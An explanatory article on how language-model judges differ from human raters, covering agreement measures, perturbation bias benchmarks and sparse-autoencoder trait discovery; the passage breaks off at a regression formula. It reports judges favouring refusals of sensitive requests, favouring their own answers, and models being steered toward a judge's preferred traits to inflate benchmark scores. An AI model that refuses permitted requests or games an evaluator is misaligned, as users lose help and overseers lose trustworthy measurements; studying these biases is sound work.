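# How language-model judges differ from human raters: refusals, empathy, formality and the search for unlisted biases

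## How a judge is compared with human raters

In LLM-as-a-judge, a developer gives a large language model (LLM), called the judge, a prompt and two answers, asks which answer is better, and records the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with human judgment and described two variants, in which the judge scores a single answer on a scale or grades with a reference solution. Research on how judges differ from people mostly uses the choice between two answers.

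Developers use verdicts mainly to rank models on a benchmark, by adding them up over many prompts, and to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from preference pairs (a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred answer), and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A judge can supply the labels at far lower cost than people can, and the public datasets Nectar and UltraFeedback contain labels from judges. A judge's preferences can therefore affect both how models rank on a leaderboard and how later models write.

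Judges mostly choose the same answers as people, but they differ in systematic ways. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, found that judges favor refusals of sensitive requests more than human raters do. Judges also put more weight on concreteness, empathy and, in academic advice, detail and formality. A human rater is anyone whose choice between two answers has been recorded, whether a paid annotator, a chatbot user or a voter on Reddit. A judge-human gap is a systematic difference between a judge's choices and human raters' choices on the same pairs of answers, and it does not by itself show who is right.

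### Win rates, ties and agreement

A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. Judges and people produce ties differently. A person calls a tie when neither answer seems better. With a judge, many researchers follow Zheng and colleagues: they run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and record a tie unless the same answer wins both times. An inconsistent judge therefore produces many ties, even on pairs where one answer is clearly better.

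Percent agreement is the share of pairs on which judge and rater give the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, on MT-bench, a set of 80 questions. For the first turn of each conversation, GPT-4 matched the human label on 66% of votes when ties counted and 85% when they did not. Two humans matched each other on 63% and 81%, and random verdicts would have matched on 33% and 50%. The often-repeated claim that judges agree with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agree with one another, uses the figures without ties. Leaving out ties also shrank the sample from 1,343 votes to 859, and presumably removed the pairs whose answers were closer in quality.

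Because some agreement comes about by luck, researchers also report a chance-corrected measure, Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side gives each verdict. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. If judge and rater each pick the left-hand answer half of the time and agree on 70% of pairs, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. The correction for chance is larger when one model is much stronger than the other. If judge and rater each favour the stronger model on 90% of pairs, chance alone yields 82% agreement, and an observed 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), on how users informally test models, makes the same point about samples in which one model wins most comparisons.

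### Three meanings of "bias"

Researchers use the word for departures from three different standards, and a judge can fail one while meeting the others.

One standard for a judge is the correct answer, which doesn't depend on what people prefer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, showing it the answers in both orders, and in 14 of 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as right. In at least one case it could solve the same problem when asked separately. Adding a reference solution to the prompt cut the failures to 3 of 20.

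A judge can also be tested for consistency, which requires no human data. Its verdict should not depend on which answer comes first. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ran four older open-weight model families as judges and swapped the order of the answers. The verdict reversed on 55.4% of pairs. Random verdicts would reverse on half the pairs, so noise alone cannot explain the figure, and position must have influenced many verdicts.

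The judge-human gap is the difference between a judge's verdicts and human preferences. In the MT-bench data, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human raters gave them, and Claude-v1 gave its own about 25% more, though Zheng and colleagues thought the data too thin to establish that models favour themselves. A judge can be perfectly consistent and still differ from human raters. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict when the order changes, but disagrees with raters who prefer shorter answers. A judge can also differ from raters when it is right, as when it prefers an accurate answer and they prefer a flattering one.

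### Scattered and one-sided disagreement

An agreement figure reflects how often a judge and human raters disagree, but it doesn't show the direction of those disagreements. For a ranking, the direction matters more than the number. Suppose models X and Y each answer the same 100 prompts, and human raters prefer X's answer on 60 and Y's on 40.

A noisy judge contradicts the raters on 20 of the 100, without any pattern. The reversals fall in proportion to each side's wins, with 12 among X's and 8 among Y's. X loses 12 wins and gains 8, so its lead shrinks to 56 wins against Y's 44.

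A biased judge also disagrees with the raters on 20 prompts, but all 20 are sensitive requests where X complied, Y refused, and the raters preferred X. Because the judge prefers the refusal every time, X finishes with 40 wins to Y's 60, which reverses the raters' ranking.

Both judges agree with the raters on 80% of pairs. Kappa does not reveal the difference between them either. It is 0.59 for the noisy judge and 0.62 for the slanted one, so the judge that reverses the ranking scores slightly better.

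In general, if raters give X a win rate $w$ and a judge reverses each verdict at random with probability $e$, the expected win rate under the judge is

$$w' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2e)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random reversals pull every win rate toward one half, but they leave it on the same side as long as $e$ is below one half. In a small sample the reversals cancel only approximately, so with 100 prompts the noisy judge would still put Y ahead about one time in twenty. With 1,000 prompts it would almost never do so. Adding prompts would not correct the slanted judge, which would still give X a win rate of 40%.

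### Who the human raters are

"Human preference" means the preference of whoever supplied the labels, and the common datasets draw on quite different people.

- LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website. Visitors put a question of their own to two anonymous models, vote for the answer they like better, and see the models' names afterwards.
- PRISM records the ratings of paid participants from many countries, who held live conversations with models and also answered a survey about themselves.
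- Community Alignment holds comparisons by annotators in several countries, and its makers built it to capture differences in taste between people.
- HH-RLHF comes from the AI company Anthropic. Crowd workers talked with a model and compared its answers, in one part of the data for helpfulness and in another for harmlessness.
- SHP and its larger successor SHP-2 take pairs of comments that people wrote under the same Reddit post. The label comes from the votes of Reddit users, none of whom was asked to compare that particular pair.

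Some datasets that researchers use alongside these contain no human choices. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 17 sources and sorted them by the origin of their labels. HH-RLHF, SHP and the Arena data have human labels, Nectar and UltraFeedback have AI labels, and several benchmarks supply their own reference choice. Agreement with these mixed labels, which is only partly a comparison with people, ranged across the 21 open-weight judges from 47.9% of pairs (a model with 0.8 billion parameters) to 72.7% (Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion).

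### What recent judges score

Wedgwood and colleagues combined LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment into 27,734 preference pairs. They kept only English prompts and the first turn of each conversation, and they removed prompts with an objectively correct answer so that factual errors would not obscure differences of taste. Three judges chose a winner for every pair. OpenAI's gpt-5.1 agreed with the human label on 70.0% of pairs, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4.5 on 68.0% and Google's gemini-3-flash-preview on 70.5%. The judges agreed with one another on about 82% of pairs.

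Independent errors could produce the 12-point gap between those figures, even if the machines share no preference that people lack. Suppose that each pair has an answer most people would favour, that a judge picks it 90% of the time and a single rater 75% of the time, and that all their errors are independent. Two judges then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, and a judge and a rater agree on 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%, which match the published figures. To show a systematic difference, researchers have to tie the disagreements to some trait of the answers, so Wedgwood and colleagues extracted traits with a sparse autoencoder (a small network that breaks a text's numerical representation into describable features) and measured how each one affects the win rate.

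The same judges also favoured the second answer, choosing it 53.1% of the time (gpt-5.1), 61.2% (claude-sonnet-4.5) and 52.1% (gemini-3-flash-preview), while human raters chose it almost exactly half of the time. Because the order was random, this preference lowers agreement with human raters without favouring one kind of answer over another, as with the noisy judge in the invented example.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared several newer models with people. Five judges re-judged 4,000 Arena battles, each consisting of one user's question, two anonymous answers and that user's vote. Nine models had written the answers. Every judge saw each battle with the answers in both orders, and the battle counted as a tie if the judge's two verdicts differed. The table gives kappa, Kendall's tau, the share of battles on which the verdict stayed the same when the answers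 were swapped, and the share of ties. Kendall's tau is the rank correlation between the judge's ordering of the nine models and the voters', and ranges from −1 for reversed orderings to 1 for identical ones.

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Same verdict in both orders | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 89.4% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 87.6% | 13.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 83.0% | 17.5% |
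| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 85.8% | 14.9% |

The kappas are far below the 0.40 that corresponds to 70% agreement, partly because of how ties were counted. Han and Kim kept only battles in which the voter had picked a winner, so every tie from a judge counts as a miss. If the votes split evenly between left and right answers, the table implies that the judges agreed with the voter on roughly 54% (Luna) to 70% (Flash-Lite) of the battles in which they named a winner. The figure for the two larger Anthropic models is about 63 to 64%. Han and Kim's prompts also differ from those of Wedgwood and colleagues, since they include factual questions and other languages, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't reveal a clear trend over time. Still, there is no sign in these figures that newer judges have closed the gap with human voters. The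 larger Claude models agree with voters less than the small Haiku does, but Han and Kim rightly don't interpret this as worse judgement.

A judge that often disagreed with voters on single battles could still rank the models as they did. For 23 pairs of models, the voters had a statistically clear favourite. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached the same conclusion as the voters on 22 of these pairs, as expected if their disagreements with voters were scattered. They needed only 25 verdicts per pair, whereas eight of the pairs needed 50 or more human votes. Luna reached a clear conclusion on only 14 pairs and agreed with the voters on seven. On 16 of the 23 pairs, it did not reliably pick the voters' favourite at any sample size up to 100 verdicts.

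It is harder to tell from the ranking whether Luna is biased or just very noisy. Luna agrees with voters 54% of the time, so its error rate is near one half, which by the formula above removes nearly all of the margin between two models. Han and Kim found that random error could account for every judge's tau, including Luna's, because nine models are too few to distinguish bias from noise. The breakdown by company is more informative. Compared with voters, Luna strongly favours Anthropic's models, and Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favour those of their own makers. All five judges rate the Mistral and Alibaba models lower than voters do.

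Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged 1,460 battles from 2026. When all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. With one vote per battle, the data cannot show whether the judges share a bias or a single vote is a poor guide to what most people would prefer.

Judges and human raters differ mainly on open-ended preferences, where nobody has written down what "better" means. They agree much more often when a question has a checkable answer or the judge works from a narrow rubric. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of factual recall, GPT-5.6 Sol matched human labels on 90 to 93% of answers, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.88. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge and annotators decided whether an answer broke a stated rule. They agreed on 86.7% of items (kappa 0.71), while the annotators agreed with one another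 on 88.9% (0.76).

### Disagreement among human raters

People also disagree with each other most on open-ended preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual labels behind two datasets that are normally distributed with one merged label per pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless they all saw a tie or only a slight difference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Kappa between annotators, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who found it significantly better.

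Carelessness explains only a small part of this disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs, the most common cause was a difference over how long and detailed an answer should be, which appeared in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting and vague prompts were also common causes. Outright errors in an answer played a part in 14% and 24% of the pairs, respectively. Some annotators also disagreed about whether the model should have refused.

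A judge cannot match every rater on a pair that divides them, so the ceiling on agreement is well below 100%, and its exact level depends on how agreement is measured. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) estimated the ceiling for some of its 20 datasets by comparing single raters with the pooled human label. On most of those datasets the judges, all models from 2024 or earlier, stayed clearly below it. Other researchers compare the judge with a majority vote but the raters with one another, which makes the judge look better by comparison. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) points this out about its own results. In the example where each rater picks the generally favoured answer 75% of the time, a majority of three picks it 84% of the time, so the same judge's agreement rises from 70% with a single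 rater to 77.5% with the majority.

High agreement with human raters doesn't prove that a judge is unbiased, because the judge and the raters may share a bias. Bavaresco and colleagues raise this possibility about their own method. A judge's verdict also gives little indication of whether human raters disagreed about a pair of responses. When Zhang and colleagues ran a standard judging prompt on MultiPref, the judge named a winner on 73.1% of the pairs where annotators agreed and on 73.8% of those where they diverged.

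## Testing a list of named biases

Researchers usually look for a judge's biases with a perturbation test, in which they change one trait of an answer and check whether the judge's verdict changes. They choose the traits in advance, so every study starts from a list of suspected biases. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) automated these tests for 12 biases and named the method CALM.

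### How a perturbation test works

1. Name a bias and the trait that would trigger it, such as needless length.
2. Ask the judge to compare two answers, and record its verdict.
3. Rewrite one answer so that it has the trait, but keep its content the same. A language model usually does the rewriting.
4. Ask the judge to compare the answers again.
5. Repeat this over many pairs and count the changed verdicts.

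One of CALM's test questions asks whether the word "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Both candidate answers are "no", but one gives a formal explanation and the other a chatty one that compares words to friends at a party. Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the formal answer. After GPT-4-Turbo rewrote that answer in an angry tone, Claude switched to the chatty one. It still called the angry answer more direct and technically precise, but objected to its confrontational tone. Both times, Claude failed to notice that the explanations wrongly placed "laughter" after "litter", when it actually comes before "lever".

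The same thing happened across the whole set of factual questions, for which GPT-4-Turbo had written a better and a worse answer. When anger was added to the better answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its verdict on 74% of pairs and GPT-4o on 76%. When anger was added to the worse answer, they changed 3% and 1%. Both judges were clearly marking answers down for anger, which made little difference to answers that had already lost.

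The test establishes that tone caused the change, but calling the change a bias depends on the researchers' assumption that tone should not count. Many people would also prefer a calm explanation to a rude one, and CALM has no human verdicts for comparison.

Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing about the answers has changed. Ye and colleagues therefore report two rates over $n$ pairs:

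$$\text{RR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[y_i = \hat{y}_i] \qquad \text{CR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[y_i = y_i^{\text{repeat}}]$$

Here $y_i$ is the first verdict, $\hat{y}_i$ is the verdict after the rewrite, and $y_i^{\text{repeat}}$ is the verdict on the same pair shown again unaltered. The robustness rate (RR) means little without the consistency rate (CR). GPT-4-Turbo changed 15.4% of its verdicts when fake citations were added, but it also changed 14.4% when it judged the same kind of pair twice, so the first figure alone is not evidence of a strong bias toward apparent authority. For ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) the figures were 33.8% and 9.4%, so the citations did have an effect. Fake citations had little effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it changed 39% of its verdicts when told that most people preferred one of the answers, compared with 8.5% on a plain repeat.

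Needless length had a small effect. When GPT-4-Turbo padded the worse answer with redundant sentences, the six judges changed between 2.3% (GPT-4o) and 11.6% (Qwen2-72B) of their verdicts. One reason may be that the padded answer was clearly worse to begin with. Ye and colleagues think biases affect verdicts more when two answers are close in quality, and they cite the larger effects in their set of preference data. That is plausible, but they tested different biases on the two sets, so their results can't confirm it.

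### From three biases to twelve

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues described three biases: a judge may favour an answer because of its position, because of its length, or because the judge wrote it. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo and colleagues (2023) studied whether judges are swayed by majority opinion, irrelevant details and well-known model names. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of fake references and attractive formatting, and judges' failure to notice errors. CALM includes most of these biases, along with the effects of emotional tone, the stated identity of the answer's author, and knowing that an answer is a revision.

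EvalBiasBench (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) has 80 handmade items covering six types of bias. That is about 13 items per type, so a single changed verdict moves a judge's score for one bias by about 7 or 8 percentage points. JudgeBiasBench, from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, is much larger, with 4,504 items. It sorts 12 biases into four categories:

- **Superficial quality:** length, authority, beauty (attractive formatting), assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness.
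- **Context:** a claim that most people prefer one answer, or the phrase "wait, wait, wait" between the answers, which makes the later one look like a correction.
- **Presentation:** position.
- **Diversity:** gender and race.

CALM and JudgeBiasBench each list 12 biases but share only about half of them. Part of the difference is deliberate, because Zhou and colleagues exclude from JudgeBiasBench failures that come from a lack of knowledge or reasoning, which they call judgment errors. A judge that accepts the claim that the square root of 36 is 7 has made such an error, even if no irrelevant trait of the answer swayed it. CALM counts a similar failure, overlooking bad logic, as a bias.

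Self-preference doesn't fit the usual test, because no rewrite can turn another model's answer into the judge's own. Counting how often a judge picks its own answers isn't enough either, since a strong model's answers may be better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores were within 0.25 of each other. The researchers then measured how often a judge chose its own answer in these pairs and subtracted a baseline calculated without its own answers, to remove the effect of its general style preferences. Across 20 models, greater capability was not associated with less self-preference, and was sometimes associated with more. This result depends on whether the pairs are equal in quality. On deliberately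 difficult cases, three human experts agreed with the automated method about which pairs were equal 79.8% of the time.

### Scoring only verdicts that were right at first

JudgeBiasBench starts from pairs with a human preference label. For the stylistic biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both answers, removing the trait from the better one and adding it to the worse one. A judge that likes the trait is then pulled toward the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues measure the pull with the bias sensitivity rate (BSR):

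$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts that were right before the change}}$$

If a judge gets 80 of 100 original pairs right and then gets 8 of those 80 wrong after the rewrite, its BSR is 10%. The other 20 pairs don't count, because the judge was already wrong on them before the trait was introduced. CALM does count such pairs, so a judge that picks the wrong answer both times is rated robust, and one that corrects itself after the rewrite is rated biased.

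Zhou and colleagues tested 11 generative judges, which write out a verdict, and 7 discriminative judges, which are reward models. Their results are the most recent for a list this broad, but the judges date from 2025 or earlier. The table gives a selection of the results in percent. Reward models have no figure for position because they score one answer at a time.

| Judge | Right before the change | BSR, all biases | Length | Formatting | Concreteness | Position |
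|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 1.7 | 9.6 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 12.3 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 9.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 80.4 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 22.2 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 12.5 | 45.8 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 (trained as a judge) | 66.1 | 42.4 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 68.6 | 30.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 83.0 | 11.4 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 7.9 | – |
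| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 83.1 | 23.3 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 18.9 | – |

Large general-purpose models were the least affected, and small models trained to judge were often the most. Accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. The two reward models in the table were equally accurate on the original pairs, but one had twice the BSR of the other. Length, formatting and position were the most persistent problems, although researchers have known about them the longest.

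The BSR probably overstates the bias of the best judges, because it ignores verdicts that change from wrong to right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 items but from wrong to right on 291, a net loss of only 2% of all items. If the traits had simply made it favor the worse answers, few verdicts would have changed from wrong to right. Many of its changes probably come from close pairs that could go either way, or from side effects of the rewriting. GPT-3.5-Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 items and from wrong to right on 118, a net loss of more than 21%. For the Skywork model in the table, the two kinds of change (288 and 243) did not differ significantly. But a small net loss doesn't prove that a judge has none of these biases, because pooling them can hide opposite effects.

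Other features of the benchmark lower the figures. After each stylistic rewrite, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the pair again, and Zhou and colleagues discarded the pair if the original winner no longer won. This step removes rewrites that accidentally improve the worse answer. In one discarded training example, a user had written "I want to argue with you", and the rewrite for formatting turned a poor reply into a useful guide to debating. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is itself a judge, and if length sways it, the filter also removes the items that show this bias. The filter removed 209 of the 500 length items, more than for any other bias, and the counts don't show how many of those were bad rewrites.

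The scores for gender and race may not measure discrimination. Zhou and colleagues put a sentence such as "I am a woman" in front of the better answer, and reward models often switched to the other one. The researchers conclude that the models have learned discriminatory associations. But the models might have switched because they mark down any answer that opens with an irrelevant remark about its author. The published scores don't compare one identity with another, so they can't separate the two explanations.

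### Training judges against the list

Zhou and colleagues also used their list to train judges. They had GPT-4o write flawed answers that prominently displayed a chosen trait, then trained the judges to prefer the sound answer. Generative judges first learned to imitate examples of GPT-4o's reasoning, then were trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct verdict. Reward models learned to score the sound answer above several flawed ones at once.

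The BSR of a generative judge built on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the added answers lowered it only to 20.7%, so those examples of bias accounted for most of the drop. A reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B reached 9.3%, compared with 31.2% under ordinary training. Performance on general benchmarks stayed roughly level, with small gains on some and losses on others.

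These judges may have learned to penalise the traits rather than ignore them. The Llama reward model was right on 77.2% of the original pairs and on 83.7% after the biases were added. A judge that ignored the traits should do about equally well on both. Adding the traits mostly to the worse answers apparently made those answers easier to spot, which suggests that the model treats a citation or a confident tone as evidence against an answer. In ordinary use, such a judge could penalise good answers that have citations. To detect this, researchers would have to add the stylistic traits to the better answer as well, but the BSR for those biases comes only from pairs where the worse answer has them.

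### Comparing judges and people on chosen factors

Most perturbation tests don't involve human raters, so they can't measure how judges differ from people. Some researchers have instead drawn up a list of factors and measured how strongly each one predicts the choices of people and of judges. The judges in these studies are now old, so the results are best read as describing earlier models, not current ones.

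Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, used 29 properties and about 5,200 conversations from Chatbot Arena. They had the original users' votes and collected verdicts from 32 models. GPT-4-Turbo rated both answers in each pair on every property, for example how friendly or how clear they were. Each property then received a value $\phi_i$ of +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B had more, and 0 if they were equal. A logistic regression estimated a weight $\alpha_i$ for each property:

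$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{29} \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The value $\sigma(\alpha_i)$ is the chance that an answer wins if it does better only on property $i$. A value of 50% means that the property makes no difference.

For freedom from severe errors, the average value was 63% for the human voters and 76% for GPT-4-Turbo. The highest value among the other 31 models was 65%. Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced models are. However, the comparison favours GPT-4-Turbo because its preferences were measured against its own judgements of what counted as an error. Human voters may have missed those errors or disagreed that they were errors. People also favoured answers that supported their own opinions and disliked it when a model admitted its limits.

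People who know a judge's preferences can also exploit them. Li and colleagues steered models toward or away from the properties that a judge preferred, which shifted their scores from judges by up to 0.59 points on MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10, and by up to 31.9 points out of 100 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared people with eight models on 13 factors, including length, fluency and the number of facts. It covered three tasks: summaries, academic advice from Reddit, and answers based on documents. Each factor's score was the number of pairs in which the preferred answer had more of it, minus the number in which it had less, divided by the total number of pairs. The researchers then checked whether people and models ranked the factors in the same order.

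A model's writing is a poor guide to how it will judge. As judges, the models came close to people, with a correlation of 0.82 for the best one. But when Oh and colleagues asked models to write answers that deserved scores from 1 to 5, the factors that distinguished the high-scoring answers barely matched human preferences, and the best correlation was 0.29. The summaries GPT-4o wrote to deserve higher scores were almost always longer.

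The correlation of 0.82 shows that people and judges order the factors similarly, but not that their preferences are equally strong. If a judge's preferences were all twice as strong as people's, the correlation would still be 1. Oh and colleagues also score each factor separately. Because long answers tend to contain more facts, a preference for facts can then look like a preference for length. Li and colleagues reduce this problem with a regression that estimates the effects of all the properties together.

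Reviews of research papers allow another kind of comparison, because reviewers already score papers on set criteria such as soundness, contribution and presentation. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) separates the noise in a reviewer's scores from the reviewer's preferences. GPT-4o was about a quarter as noisy as human reviewers. Llama 3.1 70B was about as noisy as the humans, and its preferences were further from theirs than GPT-4o's were. But human reviewers rewarded each improvement in presentation about equally, while the value GPT-4o gave to an improvement depended on the paper's other scores.

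### What a list can establish

Perturbation tests are valuable mainly because they can identify causes. In ordinary data, longer answers may win because they are more complete. If a rewrite changes only the padding and the verdict changes too, the padding is responsible. The tests are also easy to repeat, and they use the same items for every judge, so they can show that fake citations sway one judge less than another. Ordinary votes rarely support either conclusion with as much confidence.

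Researchers can test only the biases they already suspect. Neither CALM nor JudgeBiasBench lists refusals, though Wedgwood and colleagues found a clear gap between how judges and people rate them. Which traits are listed often depends on the researchers' interests or their data. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) included refusal because its authors considered what users care about in practice. *DecipherPref* (2023), a study of human preferences, left out toxic content because it was extremely rare in the data, while acknowledging that such content could strongly affect people's choices. Language models can also propose biases to test, as in a method called BiasScope. This makes lists longer, but a person or a model still has to think of each entry.

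A high score on a bias test also doesn't imply disagreement with people. CALM compares a judge with its own earlier verdict. JudgeBiasBench starts from human labels but assumes that the added trait should never affect them. The two people who checked its items were told that the trait "is never a reason to prefer a response". If human raters like neat formatting as much as a judge does, the judge will fail the test and still agree with them.

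The obvious remedy is to run the same test on people, but few researchers do. Chen and colleagues did, and their changes swayed human raters as well as models. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a study of whether models favour text written by other models, also collected some human choices. Research assistants picked GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones only 28% of the time, but picked its scientific abstracts 60% of the time. A judge that picked the machine-written text 60% of the time would therefore match these people's rate on abstracts but far exceed it on product descriptions.

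The size of an effect in a test is also a poor guide to how much it matters in ordinary data. Suppose a fake citation changes the verdict in 30% of the pairs that contain one, but only 1% of pairs do. It then changes 0.3% of all verdicts. A difference in tone that appears in 60% of pairs and changes the verdict in 5% of those changes 3% of all verdicts, ten times as many. JudgeBiasBench makes the contrast as large as possible by removing a stylistic trait from one answer and adding it to the other, whereas two real answers may differ only slightly. To estimate the effect on a leaderboard, researchers would also need to know how common the trait is and whether some models' answers have it more than others'.

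General lists also leave out traits that matter in only one field. A person who asks for legal advice may care a great deal whether an answer recommends going to court, and neither benchmark has an entry for that. A list can miss even a familiar trait if it defines that trait for another purpose. Oh and colleagues studied academic advice, where Wedgwood and colleagues later found that judges give extra weight to formality. The only formality entry among Oh and colleagues' 13 factors is whether a text is as formal as its source, which makes sense for a summary but not for advice to a student.

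## Extracting unlisted traits from preference data

A researcher who doesn't know which traits matter can look for them in the preference data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method for doing this. An algorithm finds the ways in which paired answers tend to differ, a language model describes each difference, and a regression estimates which differences are associated with being preferred. They built the method to explain human raters' choices. Wedgwood and colleagues then applied a close copy of it to language-model judges and found the judges' leanings toward refusals, empathy and concreteness.

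### From two answers to a few features

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Movva and colleagues used an embedding model from OpenAI that turns each answer into 1,536 numbers. They then subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's:

$$e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$$

What the answers share, such as their topic, largely cancels out, and the remainder represents how they differ. But few of the 1,536 numbers correspond to anything a person could name.

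A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites this difference in terms of a few features. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder computes the features from $e_\Delta$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $e_\Delta$ from the features alone:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e_\Delta - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad \hat{e}_\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make the rebuilt difference $\hat{e}_\Delta$ as close as possible to the original. The TopK step sets all but the strongest features to zero. Movva and colleagues gave the network 32 features and let about four per pair be nonzero on average. They applied this limit to whole batches of pairs, so one pair can have six nonzero features and another two.

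The limit makes the features useful. To rebuild a difference from about four numbers, the network needs features that recur across many pairs, such as one answer using lists and the other using paragraphs.

In most SAEs, feature values are either zero or positive. Movva and colleagues also allowed negative values, so a positive value means answer A has more of the trait, a negative value means answer B has more, and zero means the trait doesn't distinguish them. Without negative values, the network learned many traits twice, once for answer A having more of the trait and once for answer B.

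Thirty-two features is also far fewer than the tens of thousands researchers need when they use SAEs to study the inside of a language model. When Movva and colleagues tried up to 128, the features overlapped more and predicted preferences no better. Yet on the Community Alignment dataset, 128 features yielded 72 distinct traits with reliable descriptions, compared with 24 from the 32-feature SAE. An SAE with 32 features therefore finds the broadest differences in a dataset but leaves out many narrower ones.

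### Describing a feature and checking the description

An SAE gives each feature a value but no description. For each feature, Movva and colleagues drew five pairs from the 5% with the highest values and asked GPT-5 to describe how answer A differed from answer B. They did this with five different draws and kept the best description. One feature from the LMArena data was described as "uses Markdown-style formatting: headings, lists, bold", and one from Community Alignment as "focuses on luxury and exclusivity".

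A description that fits five extreme examples may not fit the rest, so Movva and colleagues also measured its fidelity. They randomly sampled 300 other pairs where the feature was nonzero. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, labeled each pair by whether the description applied more to A (+1), more to B (−1) or to neither (0). Fidelity is the correlation between these labels and the feature's values. They kept a description only if this correlation was statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

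That bar is still fairly low, since with 300 pairs and 32 features a correlation of about 0.18 passes. The mean correlation across seven datasets was 0.33, so many descriptions capture only part of what makes a feature active. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise researchers to read pairs with a range of feature values before relying on a description.

The SAE did much better on this test than simpler methods. On average, 19.6 of 32 SAE features received a description that passed, compared with 12.7 of the 32 raw embedding dimensions that varied most and 4.9 of 32 components from principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions along which the embedding differences vary most. It describes each pair as a mixture of all the components, so a single component rarely matches a single idea.

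### Measuring a trait's effect on the win rate

The next step relates each feature to the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each feature $j$:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma x)$$

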